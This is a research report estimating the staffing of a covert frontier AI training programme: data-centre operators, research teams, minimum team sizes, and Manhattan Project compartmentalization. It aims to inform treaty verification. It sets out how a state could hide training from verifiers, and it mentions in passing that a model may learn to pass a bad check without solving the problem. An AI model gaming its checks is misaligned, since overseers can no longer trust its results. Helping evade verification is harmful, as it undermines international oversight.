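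Software can switch from a broken server to a spare, but it can't repair the broken one, and the spares run out unless somebody replaces them. If 78% of interruptions need a technician for three hours each (the three hours are a guess), the middle programme would need 68 to 187 hours of repairs a day. An employee who works 1,750 hours a year averages 4.8 hours per calendar day, so the repairs would take 14 to 39 technicians. The largest programme would need about ten times as many. The smallest has work for at most four, but would need five to keep one on site at all hours.

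### What each job reveals

Guards and cleaners see a building full of computers and a list of people who may enter it, but they can't tell from these what the computers are doing. They are unwitting unless they learn that the computers contain AI chips.

Electricians know how much power the site uses and when. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. Hourly readings are enough to show the difference. But heavy industry also draws a steady load, so an electrician may not suspect a training run.

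Operators who watch the load more closely get better clues. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes sharp dips in power when training pauses to save a checkpoint. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts during Llama 3 training as all the chips waited or restarted together. Inference can cause smaller swings because it may involve fewer synchronised servers, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains. If a job runs at several sites, the sites' loads follow the same rhythm, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), so grid staff at the utility might see it at substations many miles apart.

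*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the same rise and fall in power that a commissioning engineer might recognise, which happens about once a second during training. In tests using only simulated data, with a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. Reinforcement learning might be harder to recognise, since the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is a form of inference. An operator glancing at a screen is also less likely to spot training than a purpose-built detector, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone in the control room knows.

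Hardware technicians can see as much as the crews who installed the racks, and they see it every day. Their repair orders needn't mention training, but the technicians still know more than enough to count as partly informed. Visiting field engineers may know as much about the equipment they service, and they report to a company outside the programme. Meta's run had repeated drive failures caused by a bug in the drives' firmware. A covert programme with the same problem would probably have to ask the manufacturer for help.

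Network engineers see thousands of servers exchanging data in sync, which looks quite different from the traffic of many separate users. It would be hard to convince them with a cover story that leaves out training.

Cluster software engineers have the clearest view of the training because they often need details of the model to fix the machines. In one case at Meta, they traced a fault to 32 neighbouring numbers among the model's two trillion, and from those to the server responsible. ByteDance's system monitors the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and raises an alarm if it suddenly rises fivefold. An engineer who answers that alarm knows that the cluster is training a model and may well know its size. She isn't necessarily witting, though, because she may believe that the authorities have declared the training.

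### Estimates for the three programmes

For the smallest programme, filling five posts around the clock (two building operators, two guards and a hardware technician) takes 25 people, and a few managers and engineers bring the minimum to about 30. The range for the largest programme is based on the 0.3 to 1 person per megawatt given above. The range for the middle programme falls between these and allows for the extra repair work.

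The last column counts hardware technicians, network engineers, cluster software engineers, and the managers and operators who watch the load closely. There seem to be no public counts of the network and cluster engineers who look after a single site, so their numbers are a judgement: 5 to 15 people for the smallest programme, 20 to 50 for the middle one and 50 to 150 for the largest.

| H100-equivalents | Operating staff | Staff per MW | At least partly informed |
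|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 to 80 | 2 to 6 | 10 to 30 |
| 100,000 | 80 to 300 | 0.6 to 2 | 40 to 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 to 1,500 | 0.3 to 1 | 200 to 600 |

These are the numbers at any one time, and more people will pass through. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2024), 69% of data-centre operators had lost staff in the past year. Turnover is highest among junior facilities employees, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), so many of those leaving a covert site would know little about it. Goldman and Rapp (2026), in *Inside today’s AI data centers*, cite experts who say that AI sites are never really finished, because owners keep extending and refitting them. Each refit also brings in another short-term crew, when the cluster may already be running.

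## The research and engineering teams behind frontier models

Technicians and cluster engineers keep the machines working, while researchers decide what to train on them, with what data and by what method. These researchers are normally fairly easy to count, because many developers end the technical report on a new model with a list of everyone who contributed. A covert effort would publish no such list, but it would still need people to do this work.

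The lists don't cover every developer equally well. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites the reports on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 with only Anthropic and OpenAI as authors. Most of the lists below come from Chinese and South Korean developers, whose models are somewhat less capable than the best ones. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks its model below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but above every other model it tested. The teams that built the best models may be larger than any listed here.

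### Counting the names

DeepSeek has the longest lists. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 270 names under research and engineering, and 48 under business and compliance. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) listed 465 and 126 in the same categories. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, sorts people by rank, and *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits seven technical leads, 48 core contributors, 124 other contributors and six advisers.

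South Korean developers credit fewer people. SK Telecom lists 60 in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and 43 in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The start-up Upstage lists 52 in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

For three other models, citations give minimum author counts. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on training DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, names at least 105 authors of DeepSeek-V3 in its references. For Kimi K2, the references of *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the author line of *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) together name at least 111 authors. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* names at least 77 authors of Kimi K3, but the full number is probably above 200, because Kimi K3 has 24 authors with the surname Li, compared with nine in the reference to Kimi K2.

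In the table, the core group means leads and core contributors where the developer marks them, and otherwise the technical staff.

| Year | Model | Developer | People listed | Core group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | at least 105 | not given |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | at least 111 | not given |
| 2026 | A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 60 | 25 |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 185 | 55 |
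| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 318 | 270 (technical staff) |
| 2026 | Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 52 | 39 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | at least 77 | not given |
| 2026 | A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 43 | 40 (technical staff) |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 591 | 465 (technical staff) |

Larger sites need more builders, but the number of researchers seems to depend little on the site's size. Research teams spend most of their time deciding what to run. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or images), with about 16 billion of the model's weights active for each token. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, pre-training took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, which the smallest reference programme could do in 12 days. Yet the model has the longest list of names in the table, partly because the same people also work on DeepSeek's other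 models and its products.

### How to read a list

Some developers credit people generously. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), from Google, names 88 people between Aagnes and Hauth alone, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Of the 52 people on Upstage's list, 12 work at universities, including Stanford and New York University. Some of these people may have given only advice.

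The categories are loose too. Six people whom DeepSeek listed under research and engineering for V4 appear under business and compliance for V4.1-Flash. The company's list also grew by 273 names between the two models. That would be a lot of hiring for a few months, so part of the growth may come from a change in who gets credit.

A covert effort could do without many of the people on these lists. It would have no customers, so it wouldn't need a sales team or most of the compliance staff. It also wouldn't need to prepare a public release. For GLM-5, Z.ai worked with seven Chinese chip platforms to make the model run on their hardware, and it thanks 52 outside companies and software projects for their support at the launch. A covert effort would have to avoid all of these partnerships, since each one gives a group of outsiders an early look at the model.

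A covert project might not need a second team if its model left out images and video. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Z.ai model that can process images and credits at least 87 people. Only 11 of their names also appear on the GLM-5 list, so about 75 seem to be separate staff. Four of the 11 are among GLM-5's seven technical leads. The reduction in staff may be smaller for newer models, because developers have begun to train on text and images together from the start, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash.

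Contributor lists omit some of the people who work on a model. SK Telecom credits two people for computing infrastructure on A.X K2, but two people can't keep a large cluster running around the clock. The rest presumably work for a data-centre operator or in a department whose staff aren't credited on papers. Contractors who write or grade training examples are rarely listed either.

Successive lists also give a rough idea of turnover. Of the 105 DeepSeek-V3 authors, 78 appear on the V4 list about a year and a half later, five of them marked as having left. If the 27 missing people also left, DeepSeek lost about a fifth of the group each year. The true rate is probably lower, since at least two of the missing names return on the V4.1-Flash list. SK Telecom's team changed faster. Of the 60 people on the A.X K1 list, 25 are absent from the A.X K2 list seven months later, and eight new people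 have joined. At least 68 people therefore worked on one model or the other, more than either list shows.

### What the researchers do

SK Telecom's list for A.X K2 is the only one here that sorts technical staff by type of work. It has 20 people in data engineering, 18 in model engineering and two in infrastructure. Model engineering is broad and presumably covers model design, the training run and most of the later training. DeepSeek's reports cite its own papers on single components, which show the size of some narrower groups.

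Data engineers collect text and images, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and choose how much of each kind of material to include. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek filtered out text written by weaker AI models, rebuilt its web crawler because it had favoured pages without pictures, and brought in more subject experts to define good data. Half of SK Telecom's technical staff did this kind of work. The purpose would be hard to hide from them, because few projects other than a very large training run need tens of trillions of tokens.

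Other researchers design the architecture, meaning the way the parts of the network connect. They test ideas on small models and then on a series of larger ones, to predict what will happen at full size. DeepSeek's paper on a new kind of connection between layers has 20 authors, while its paper on spreading work evenly among the specialised parts of a network has only five. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is below the limit of 16 at which monitoring would begin under the draft agreement. A researcher who runs such tests may never use the main cluster, in which case people watching it would not notice her. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so somebody has to try the promising ones on more chips.

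Infrastructure engineers write the software that splits the model across thousands of chips and keeps them all busy. Restarting machines after a fault is a separate job, although in a small team the same person might do both. Five people wrote DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for fast matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training. One of them also appears to have co-written both architecture papers. Someone like that can speed up every part of a project but also learns about all of it.

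The pre-training run probably needs the fewest people, because developers fix most of the settings beforehand. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in about 447,000 steps, each using the same amount of data. A schedule set how far the weights could move at each step. After 34 trillion tokens, the engineers lengthened the passages the model could read at once. They report no instability. No list shows how many people watched the run, but about a dozen could cover every shift with two on duty. They would know the model's size and how well it was learning.

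Somebody must supply tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek defines a task as a problem, an environment to work in (such as a computer with a faulty program on it) and a way to check the answer. A bad check can spoil the training, because the model may learn to pass it without solving the problem. DeepSeek used standard training methods for V4.1-Flash and attributes essentially all of the model's gains at this stage to more and better tasks. The lists don't separate the people who build tasks from the rest. DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical reasoning, has nine authors, which suggests that a small group can handle one subject.

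Evaluators measure what the model can do, and AI systems now do much of the testing. To judge websites built by GLM-5, Z.ai used an AI agent that clicked through each site and checked it against a list of requirements. On a sample of 130 requirements, the agent agreed with human experts 94% of the time. Its ranking of eight models had a correlation of about 0.86 with theirs. A covert effort might therefore need few evaluators, but any who saw the scores could compare them with published ones. Evaluators who saw scores higher than those of any permitted model would know that someone had broken the agreement, whatever their manager had told them.

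A covert effort staffed like these developers' teams would need about 150 to 300 researchers and engineers. The top of the range comes from DeepSeek-V4, which lists 260 technical staff, excluding those who had left. GLM-5 lists 179 people, excluding advisers, and some of them must have worked on the release. A much smaller team can build a large language model, as SK Telecom did with 40 people, but not necessarily one near the frontier. The range should hold for all three reference programmes, because a larger cluster mainly adds infrastructure work.

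Nearly all of these people would be at least partly informed, and they would be witting unless the state convinced them that it had declared the project. The state would have to keep them convinced for as long as they worked there, even though they could read the agreement and might have friends at declared laboratories.

### Labellers, testers and partners

Many people outside the company also contribute to a model. Some write good answers for it to imitate or grade the answers it gives, and others try out early versions. *GLM-5* describes some of this work, mostly for the tests that measure the finished model. Graduate students with training in translation prepared or checked 1,973 translation examples. Native speakers in several countries supplied material for 141 test conversations, and experts reviewed 450 sets of difficult instructions. With 200 tests of software tools and 85 programming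 tasks, that makes about 2,850 items. If each took two hours to prepare and check (a guess), the total is about 5,700 hours, or a year's work for just over three people.

Training takes far more examples than testing, and until recently people wrote many of them by hand. DeepSeek now has AI agents do much of this work. For programming tasks, one agent checks whether a piece of software will run and designs a task around it. A second sets up the environment and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several others then attempt the task, another checks it for errors and ways to cheat, and another fixes any problems. DeepSeek says its model's ability to construct tasks is still far from perfect. A developer also needs a fairly capable model before it can work this way.

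DeepSeek still relies on people for its raw material, which includes public software on GitHub, records of how its own staff and outside partners use its models, and failures that its employees report. A covert effort could copy the public software and learn from its own staff, but without outside partners it would lose much of the evidence about where the model fails in ordinary use.

A covert effort also could not test its model in public. Before announcing GLM-5, Z.ai released it under the name Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Users tried to guess who had made it. By Z.ai's preliminary count, 25% thought it was Anthropic's, 20% DeepSeek's and 10% xAI's, and the other 45% were right. Some of them may have been guessing from rumours, but a similar trial would still be too risky for a government with a secret model.

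A secret effort could probably avoid most outside labour, with some loss of quality. Its leaders might still want specialists, such as mathematicians to write problems that the model can't yet solve. A specialist who saw only a few of the model's answers wouldn't know where it was trained or how large it was, but she might notice that it was better than anything on the market. That would make her more useful to a verifier than most of the people who built the site, even after just a week on the project.

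### How many people could do the work

The number of suitable experts depends on how strictly one defines them. Scher and colleagues' estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at an AI chip company. They consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. A team the size of DeepSeek-V4's would take about 1% of a pool of 30,000 experts, or more than 5% of a pool of 5,000.

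A state that cheats would recruit mainly its own citizens, which shrinks the pool. The contributor lists for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K2 together name at least 755 people, excluding advisers and DeepSeek's business staff. A covert Chinese team of 200 drawn from those three companies would take more than a quarter of the people named, and their colleagues would surely wonder where they had gone.

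It is less certain that a verifier would notice. It could start from the published lists and check where each person works now, which fits the draft agreement's plan to track researchers' employment. But Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If so, most researchers would change jobs and stop publishing for innocent reasons. A verifier would have to look for people whose new jobs can't be confirmed, which takes interviews and employment records as well as a list of names.

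Names alone also don't always identify a person. DeepSeek lists some staff only by their initials, and the research list for V4.1-Flash contains three pairs of people with identical names. Z.ai added Chinese characters to distinguish two contributors named Shuang Li.

A state could also hire people who have never been on a list. DeepSeek's technical list grew from 270 names to 465 between V4 and V4.1-Flash. If many of the additions were new recruits, a developer can absorb newcomers quickly. The newcomers would still need experienced people to direct them. GLM-5 had seven technical leads. People at that level are well known in their field, so a verifier with limited time would do best to start with them.

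## The smallest team that could train a near-frontier model

Developers normally use 150 to 300 people for this work, but a government that feared leaks more than delays would try to manage with fewer. In a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked some of the staff who had trained GPT-4.5 how small a team could retrain a model as good as GPT-4. They estimated about five to ten people, compared with the hundreds it had taken to train GPT-4.5.

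GPT-4 was two years old by then, and those five to ten people would have started with everything OpenAI had built and learned since, including working code, cleaned data, a cluster that other people kept running, and knowledge of which methods work. A covert team would have to acquire all of this.

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes parts of the same conversation that describe what the hundreds of people worked on. No single cluster was large enough, so they had to spread the training over several, which meant changing the software they had used for GPT-4. They did very large trial runs to find problems before the real one. They built tools to tell a broken chip from a mistake in the code. One bug caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, and they kept looking for it even though it would have been easy to ignore. At one point their status tracker forecast that training would take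 two years, and the forecast fell as they fixed such problems.

Much of this work was necessary because nobody at OpenAI had trained a model that large before. A team that repeats a known result can skip some of it.

### Small organisations that have trained large models

Arcee AI, a start-up in San Francisco, has only 30 people, according to VentureBeat. It used to adapt other developers' models for its customers, but in January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, says in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that thirteen people worked on the model every day. The company made four models in six months for $20 million, including salaries.

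Thirteen is too low a count because two other companies helped Arcee. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) names 66 people: 29 at Arcee, seven at Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters, and 30 at DatologyAI, which prepared the training data. The 29 are almost the whole of Arcee, so some of them presumably did other jobs. Counting Arcee's thirteen, Prime Intellect's seven and DatologyAI's 27 technical staff, without its three leaders, gives 47 people, though some of the 27 may have spent little time on Trinity.

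Prime Intellect also has its own model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 authors, including all seven of the Prime Intellect staff who worked on Trinity. They started from the published weights of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which Z.ai had only pre-trained, and did only the post-training themselves, on up to 512 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s. In their own tests, INTELLECT-3 solved 88% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, ahead of DeepSeek's best models at the time and level with GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many weights.

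The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trains its Olmo models from scratch and publishes their weights, data and code. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits 18 people with the base model (the result of pre-training) and at least nine with post-training. One person is in both groups, so the total is at least 26. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its largest model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the final evaluation. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding wages and the research before the run.

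| Model | People | Starting point | Chips | Cost | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Z.ai's weights | up to 512 H200s | not given | level with GLM-4.6 in mathematics |
| Olmo 3 | at least 26 (on Olmo 2) | from scratch | 1,024 H100s | $2.75 million (chips only) | best fully open model of its size, by Ai2's account |
| Trinity Large | about 47 | from scratch | 2,048 B300s | $20 million (with three smaller models) | base model similar to that of GLM-4.5 |

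None of these was near the frontier when it came out. Arcee had aimed to match GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in July 2025, and by January Z.ai had improved it twice. The best models from companies outside the leading American laboratories came from larger teams. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each have more than 100 authors, and Kimi K3 probably has more than 200. DeepSeek-V3's famous cost of $5.576 million doesn't imply a small team, because, as *Olmo 3* points out, it covers only the chip time.

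The three smaller projects also used far less compute than a covert programme would. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens with 13 billion parameters active per token, so its pre-training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The Decoder reports that pre-training lasted 33 days. The smallest reference programme could do the same work in four days, and about 26 times as much in 100 days. No team of this size seems to have published a training run on that scale.

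There is also a selection problem, since small teams that fail rarely write a report about it. Arcee acknowledged in its announcement that there was no guarantee the run would work. But success doesn't seem to be very unusual. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects interview and has worked on the Olmo models, as saying that many Chinese companies came close to the best open models in only six months, and that some of them started only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert doesn't say how many people they used.

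### What published recipes leave out

Arcee could move quickly because other companies had published their methods. Atkins told Interconnects that his team spent about two months choosing a design from research papers. They preferred methods that another laboratory had used, or that came from a reputable team with convincing tests. For example, they chose Muon, a fairly new rule for adjusting the weights after each batch, largely because Moonshot had just trained Kimi K2 with it. Lambert said Ai2 would have wanted to test it first. Arcee also adapted DeepSeek-V3's way of spreading work across the network and built its training software on TorchTitan, a public code library.

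A good technical report contains most of what an engineer needs to rebuild the network. Sirovatka and colleagues give the number and size of the layers, the equations that connect them, the settings of the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) and when they changed the batch size. They also give the amount of data in each phase of training and describe how the mix shifted from general web pages towards code, mathematics and science.

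They don't provide the data itself. DatologyAI used AI models to write more than 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by rephrasing good web pages in different styles. Anyone following the recipe would have to repeat this work, which may be the hardest part to do well. DatologyAI says data quality had become the limiting factor for Arcee, but it sells data preparation and so has a commercial interest in saying this. Ai2's data is free to download, but Lambert thought there wasn't enough of it and that it would produce a slightly worse model.

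Post-training is harder to copy. *Olmo 3* explains that the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed, so the team has to run several experiments to find the right settings for each base model. Even then, the final runs took about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability. Developers also need a large supply of tasks, and they seldom publish theirs. Senghaas and colleagues did release all their tasks and software, but they still consider open tools inferior to those inside the leading laboratories.

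The effect on a finished model can be large. The first public version of Trinity Large, which had only light post-training, scored 24% on the same 2025 mathematics competition. Atkins said that a version with more reinforcement learning was already scoring in the mid-eighties. He still thought Arcee had much to do at this stage, and he expected the next improvements to come from training on a hundred kinds of task instead of ten.

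Recipes are also a poor guide to what goes wrong in a large run. Trinity Large sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. Arcee's two smaller Trinity models had trained smoothly, and the large one also seemed to until about a trillion tokens, when some experts began to receive far too much of the work and the model stopped improving. The engineers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and made two other adjustments. Each change helped for a while, but then the problem came back.

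One team spent the first ten days of its project's most expensive stage on failed runs. Because it was short of time, it then made six changes at once, and the next run was stable. It never tested the changes separately, so it doesn't know which of them fixed the instability. Another team can copy all six, but if its model has a different shape, it may run into a different problem and need someone experienced enough to guess the cause.

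### Repeating a result and going beyond it

Epoch AI found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. A team that relied on published weights and recipes would therefore start about four months behind the frontier. If it then took six months to train its own model, as Arcee did, it would finish about ten months behind. The gap could be larger if open models do better on published tests than in ordinary use.

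If an international agreement stopped the leading laboratories from advancing the frontier, a follower would no longer fall behind while it worked. A recipe published before the agreement would stay current for years, and a covert team that applied it with much more computing power might overtake every permitted model without any new ideas. The size of team needed to repeat a known result may therefore matter more to a verifier than the size needed to improve on it.

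Once the covert team had exhausted the published methods, it would have to find its own to keep improving, because the agreement would also stop most researchers from publishing new ones. Some of this research could be cheap and almost undetectable, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed only a few chips. But Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Scher, found that several of the most important innovations bring a different benefit in large training runs than in small ones, and a few researchers with a few chips can't tell which of their ideas this applies to.

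Researchers also spend time on ideas that don't work. Arcee tried a new way of dividing text into tokens that needed 29% fewer tokens for English. It didn't produce a better model in small tests, so the team went back to the standard method. A larger group might have tried again at a larger scale, but Arcee had a deadline and a few dozen people, so it could follow up on very few such ideas.

A small research staff would slow a covert programme more if frontier research is limited mainly by people rather than chips. Scher notes that nobody has publicly settled which is the main limit. If it is chips, a state with a large hidden cluster could make progress with few researchers. If it is people, the state would need something closer to the hundred or more who made DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

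### How much work AI agents can take over

The cases above are mostly from 2025, and AI systems have since taken over more of the work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates.

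OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the tasks and direct the work. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

These figures come from companies that sell the systems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the papers. The sample is only two papers, and the developers of both models have since released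 stronger ones. Still, the test suggests that agents save more labour when the goal is to build something known than when it is to discover something new.

A share of the code also differs from a share of the labour, because somebody has to decide what the code should do, check it, and notice when a run is going wrong. According to Lockwood, OpenAI staff said that when a run looked bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. An agent that stopped the run at every scare would waste a lot of computing time, but never stopping it could be worse.

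A covert team might not have the best agents, either. Claude and OpenAI's models run on their makers' computers, so the makers could see what the team asked for. The team could avoid this by running an open model on its own chips, but its agents would be somewhat weaker.

### A floor for 2026

Together, the people who worked on Trinity and INTELLECT-3 cover everything a small team would have to do. Arcee's 13 people and DatologyAI's 27 handled Trinity and its data, and Prime Intellect's 22 could handle the clusters and post-training. That makes 62 people, with the seven who worked on both models counted once.

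If the 62 people spent half their time writing, testing and repairing code, and agents now save three quarters of that time, the same work would take 62 × (0.5 + 0.125), or about 39 people. Both fractions are guesses, and the saving would be smaller if these teams were already using AI tools heavily, which seems likely. A reasonable floor for training a model from scratch with known methods is therefore about 40 people, with a range of 30 to 60. Starting from published weights would lower the floor, perhaps to between 15 and 25 people, since the same calculation reduces the INTELLECT-3 team from 22 people to 14.

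Current evidence doesn't justify an estimate much below 100 people for a team that has to go beyond published methods. The smallest author lists for models that came close to the frontier have about 100 names, and AI agents seem to help least with developing new methods.

These minimum estimates fit the smallest reference programme best. Even there, the team would use many times more computing than Arcee did, and might meet problems no small team has reported. The larger programmes would need more infrastructure engineers, as OpenAI did when GPT-4.5 needed more than a single cluster. None of the estimates include the staff who run the site, who could easily outnumber a research team of 40.

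A government might not want a team this small. In a team of 40, few people could replace a leader who falls ill or wants to leave, and one long failure could delay the project by months. The government would probably accept these risks only if it worried more about exposure than delay.

For a verifier, the difference between 40 people and 200 is large. A team of 40 would take only about one in 20 of the people on the contributor lists of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which ordinary job changes could hide, while a team of 200 would take more than a quarter. But people in a small team each do several jobs and talk to everyone else, so their leaders would find it very hard to keep any of them from learning what the whole project was for.

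## How compartmentalization limited knowledge in the Manhattan Project

In a team of 40, almost everyone will learn what the project is for, but a large organisation can use compartmentalization, telling each worker only what their own task requires, to keep most of them from finding out. The Manhattan Project set the pattern for many later secret programmes, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The US government has since published all 36 volumes of the project's official history, so outsiders can check how well the method worked.

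### Dividing the work

The interface between two groups is the information they have to share. A power company has a narrow interface with a factory, because it needs little more than a location, a number of megawatts and a date. Two groups that design parts of the same new machine have a wide interface, because a change to one part can force a change to the other. Compartmentalization works well where interfaces are narrow, but even then somebody has to write the specifications and fit the parts together, and that person usually has to know what the whole project is for.

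The number of witting people is therefore a sum over the job groups:

W = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nₖsₖ

Here n is the number of people in a group and s is the share who must know the secret. Suppose a programme has 2,000 builders, 150 operating staff and 200 researchers, and that 0.5%, 10% and 50% of them must know (shares chosen only for illustration). Then W, the total number who must know, is 10 + 15 + 100, or 125 of 2,350 people. Researchers are less than a tenth of the headcount but four fifths of those who know. Doubling the number of builders would add ten people who know, while telling every researcher would add a hundred.

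The formula counts only people who must know, but others will guess or overhear, so the true number of people who know is higher. Secrecy also requires security staff. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, reports that the project's security division took on 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the army's counterintelligence staff, as well as many civilians. Some of them would have needed to know a good deal, since a censor who reads letters for hints must be able to recognise one.

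### Half a million workers

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), an article on Wellerstein's history blog Restricted Data, takes its figures from the project's own personnel report. In late 1942 the bomb existed only on paper. By June 1944 the project's contractors employed 125,310 people. AI Frontiers gives a peak of nearly 129,000, which may be higher because it includes military personnel.

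Far more people worked on the project in total than at its peak, because workers kept leaving. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these came before the war ended in August 1945. The wartime figure is nearly four times the peak, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 times for the data centres in Texas. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about 20% of construction workers left in an average month. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, the monthly rate was 17% for construction workers and 6.6% for the people who ran the plants. The total may count some workers twice because they left and came back, but the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* also puts the number employed at more than 500,000.

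By the end of the war, several hundred thousand former workers were living all over the country. They did little damage to secrecy because most of them knew so little. People could have classified information only if they needed it for their job, and only as much as the job required. Managers organised staff into small teams that could not inspect one another's work or discuss it. The army also divided blueprints and equipment orders so that no draughtsman or supplier saw much of the whole.

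Most workers did not know exactly what their own plant made, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. At one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, managers gave the staff a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. He says the people under them had no idea what they were doing.

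Nobody seems to have counted the people who knew that the project was building an atomic bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says only that most workers did not know. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had at most a couple of thousand employees, or less than 2% of the peak workforce. Not all of them knew, but some scientists and officials elsewhere did, so the total may have been in the low thousands.

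Los Alamos was a deliberate exception to the compartmentalization rules. When Feynman arrived, a colleague was explaining everything the theorists had worked out about the bomb. Hans Bethe, one of the senior physicists, tested his ideas by arguing with Feynman, who had just finished his doctorate. The scientists needed this freedom because nobody could specify the bomb's parts before understanding the whole. Feynman says the army's policy was to keep all of the laboratory's information in one place. The army put a fence around the town, and censors read the mail.

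Contact with other laboratories was much more restricted. In June 1943 General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, agreed to rules for exchanging information between Los Alamos and the laboratory in Chicago. The rules named the people who could take part and listed what they could discuss, which did not include weapons or the timetable. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, or a named group leader visited Chicago.

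Groves could not choose key people for their loyalty alone. Oppenheimer had friends and relatives with communist connections, and a counterintelligence officer reported in 1943 that he might still have links to the Communist Party. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway because he considered him essential. A covert AI programme would face the same problem with its technical leads, since few people can do their jobs.

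### Congress and the newspapers

Groves applied the need-to-know rule to members of Congress too. Until 1944 the War Department paid for the project out of a general engineering budget. But it expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, which was too much to request without an explanation. In February 1944 the Secretary of War and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, who promised to get the money approved without revealing what it was for. In June officials briefed four senators.

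Most members accepted this, but Albert Engel of Michigan did not. In February 1945 he told the War Department that he had heard rumours of waste and wanted more information before approving the next year's money. He also insisted on inspecting the sites. Officials persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House by promising him a visit, and in May he toured Oak Ridge with four other congressmen. In all, twelve of the 531 members of Congress received a briefing or a tour before the bomb was used.

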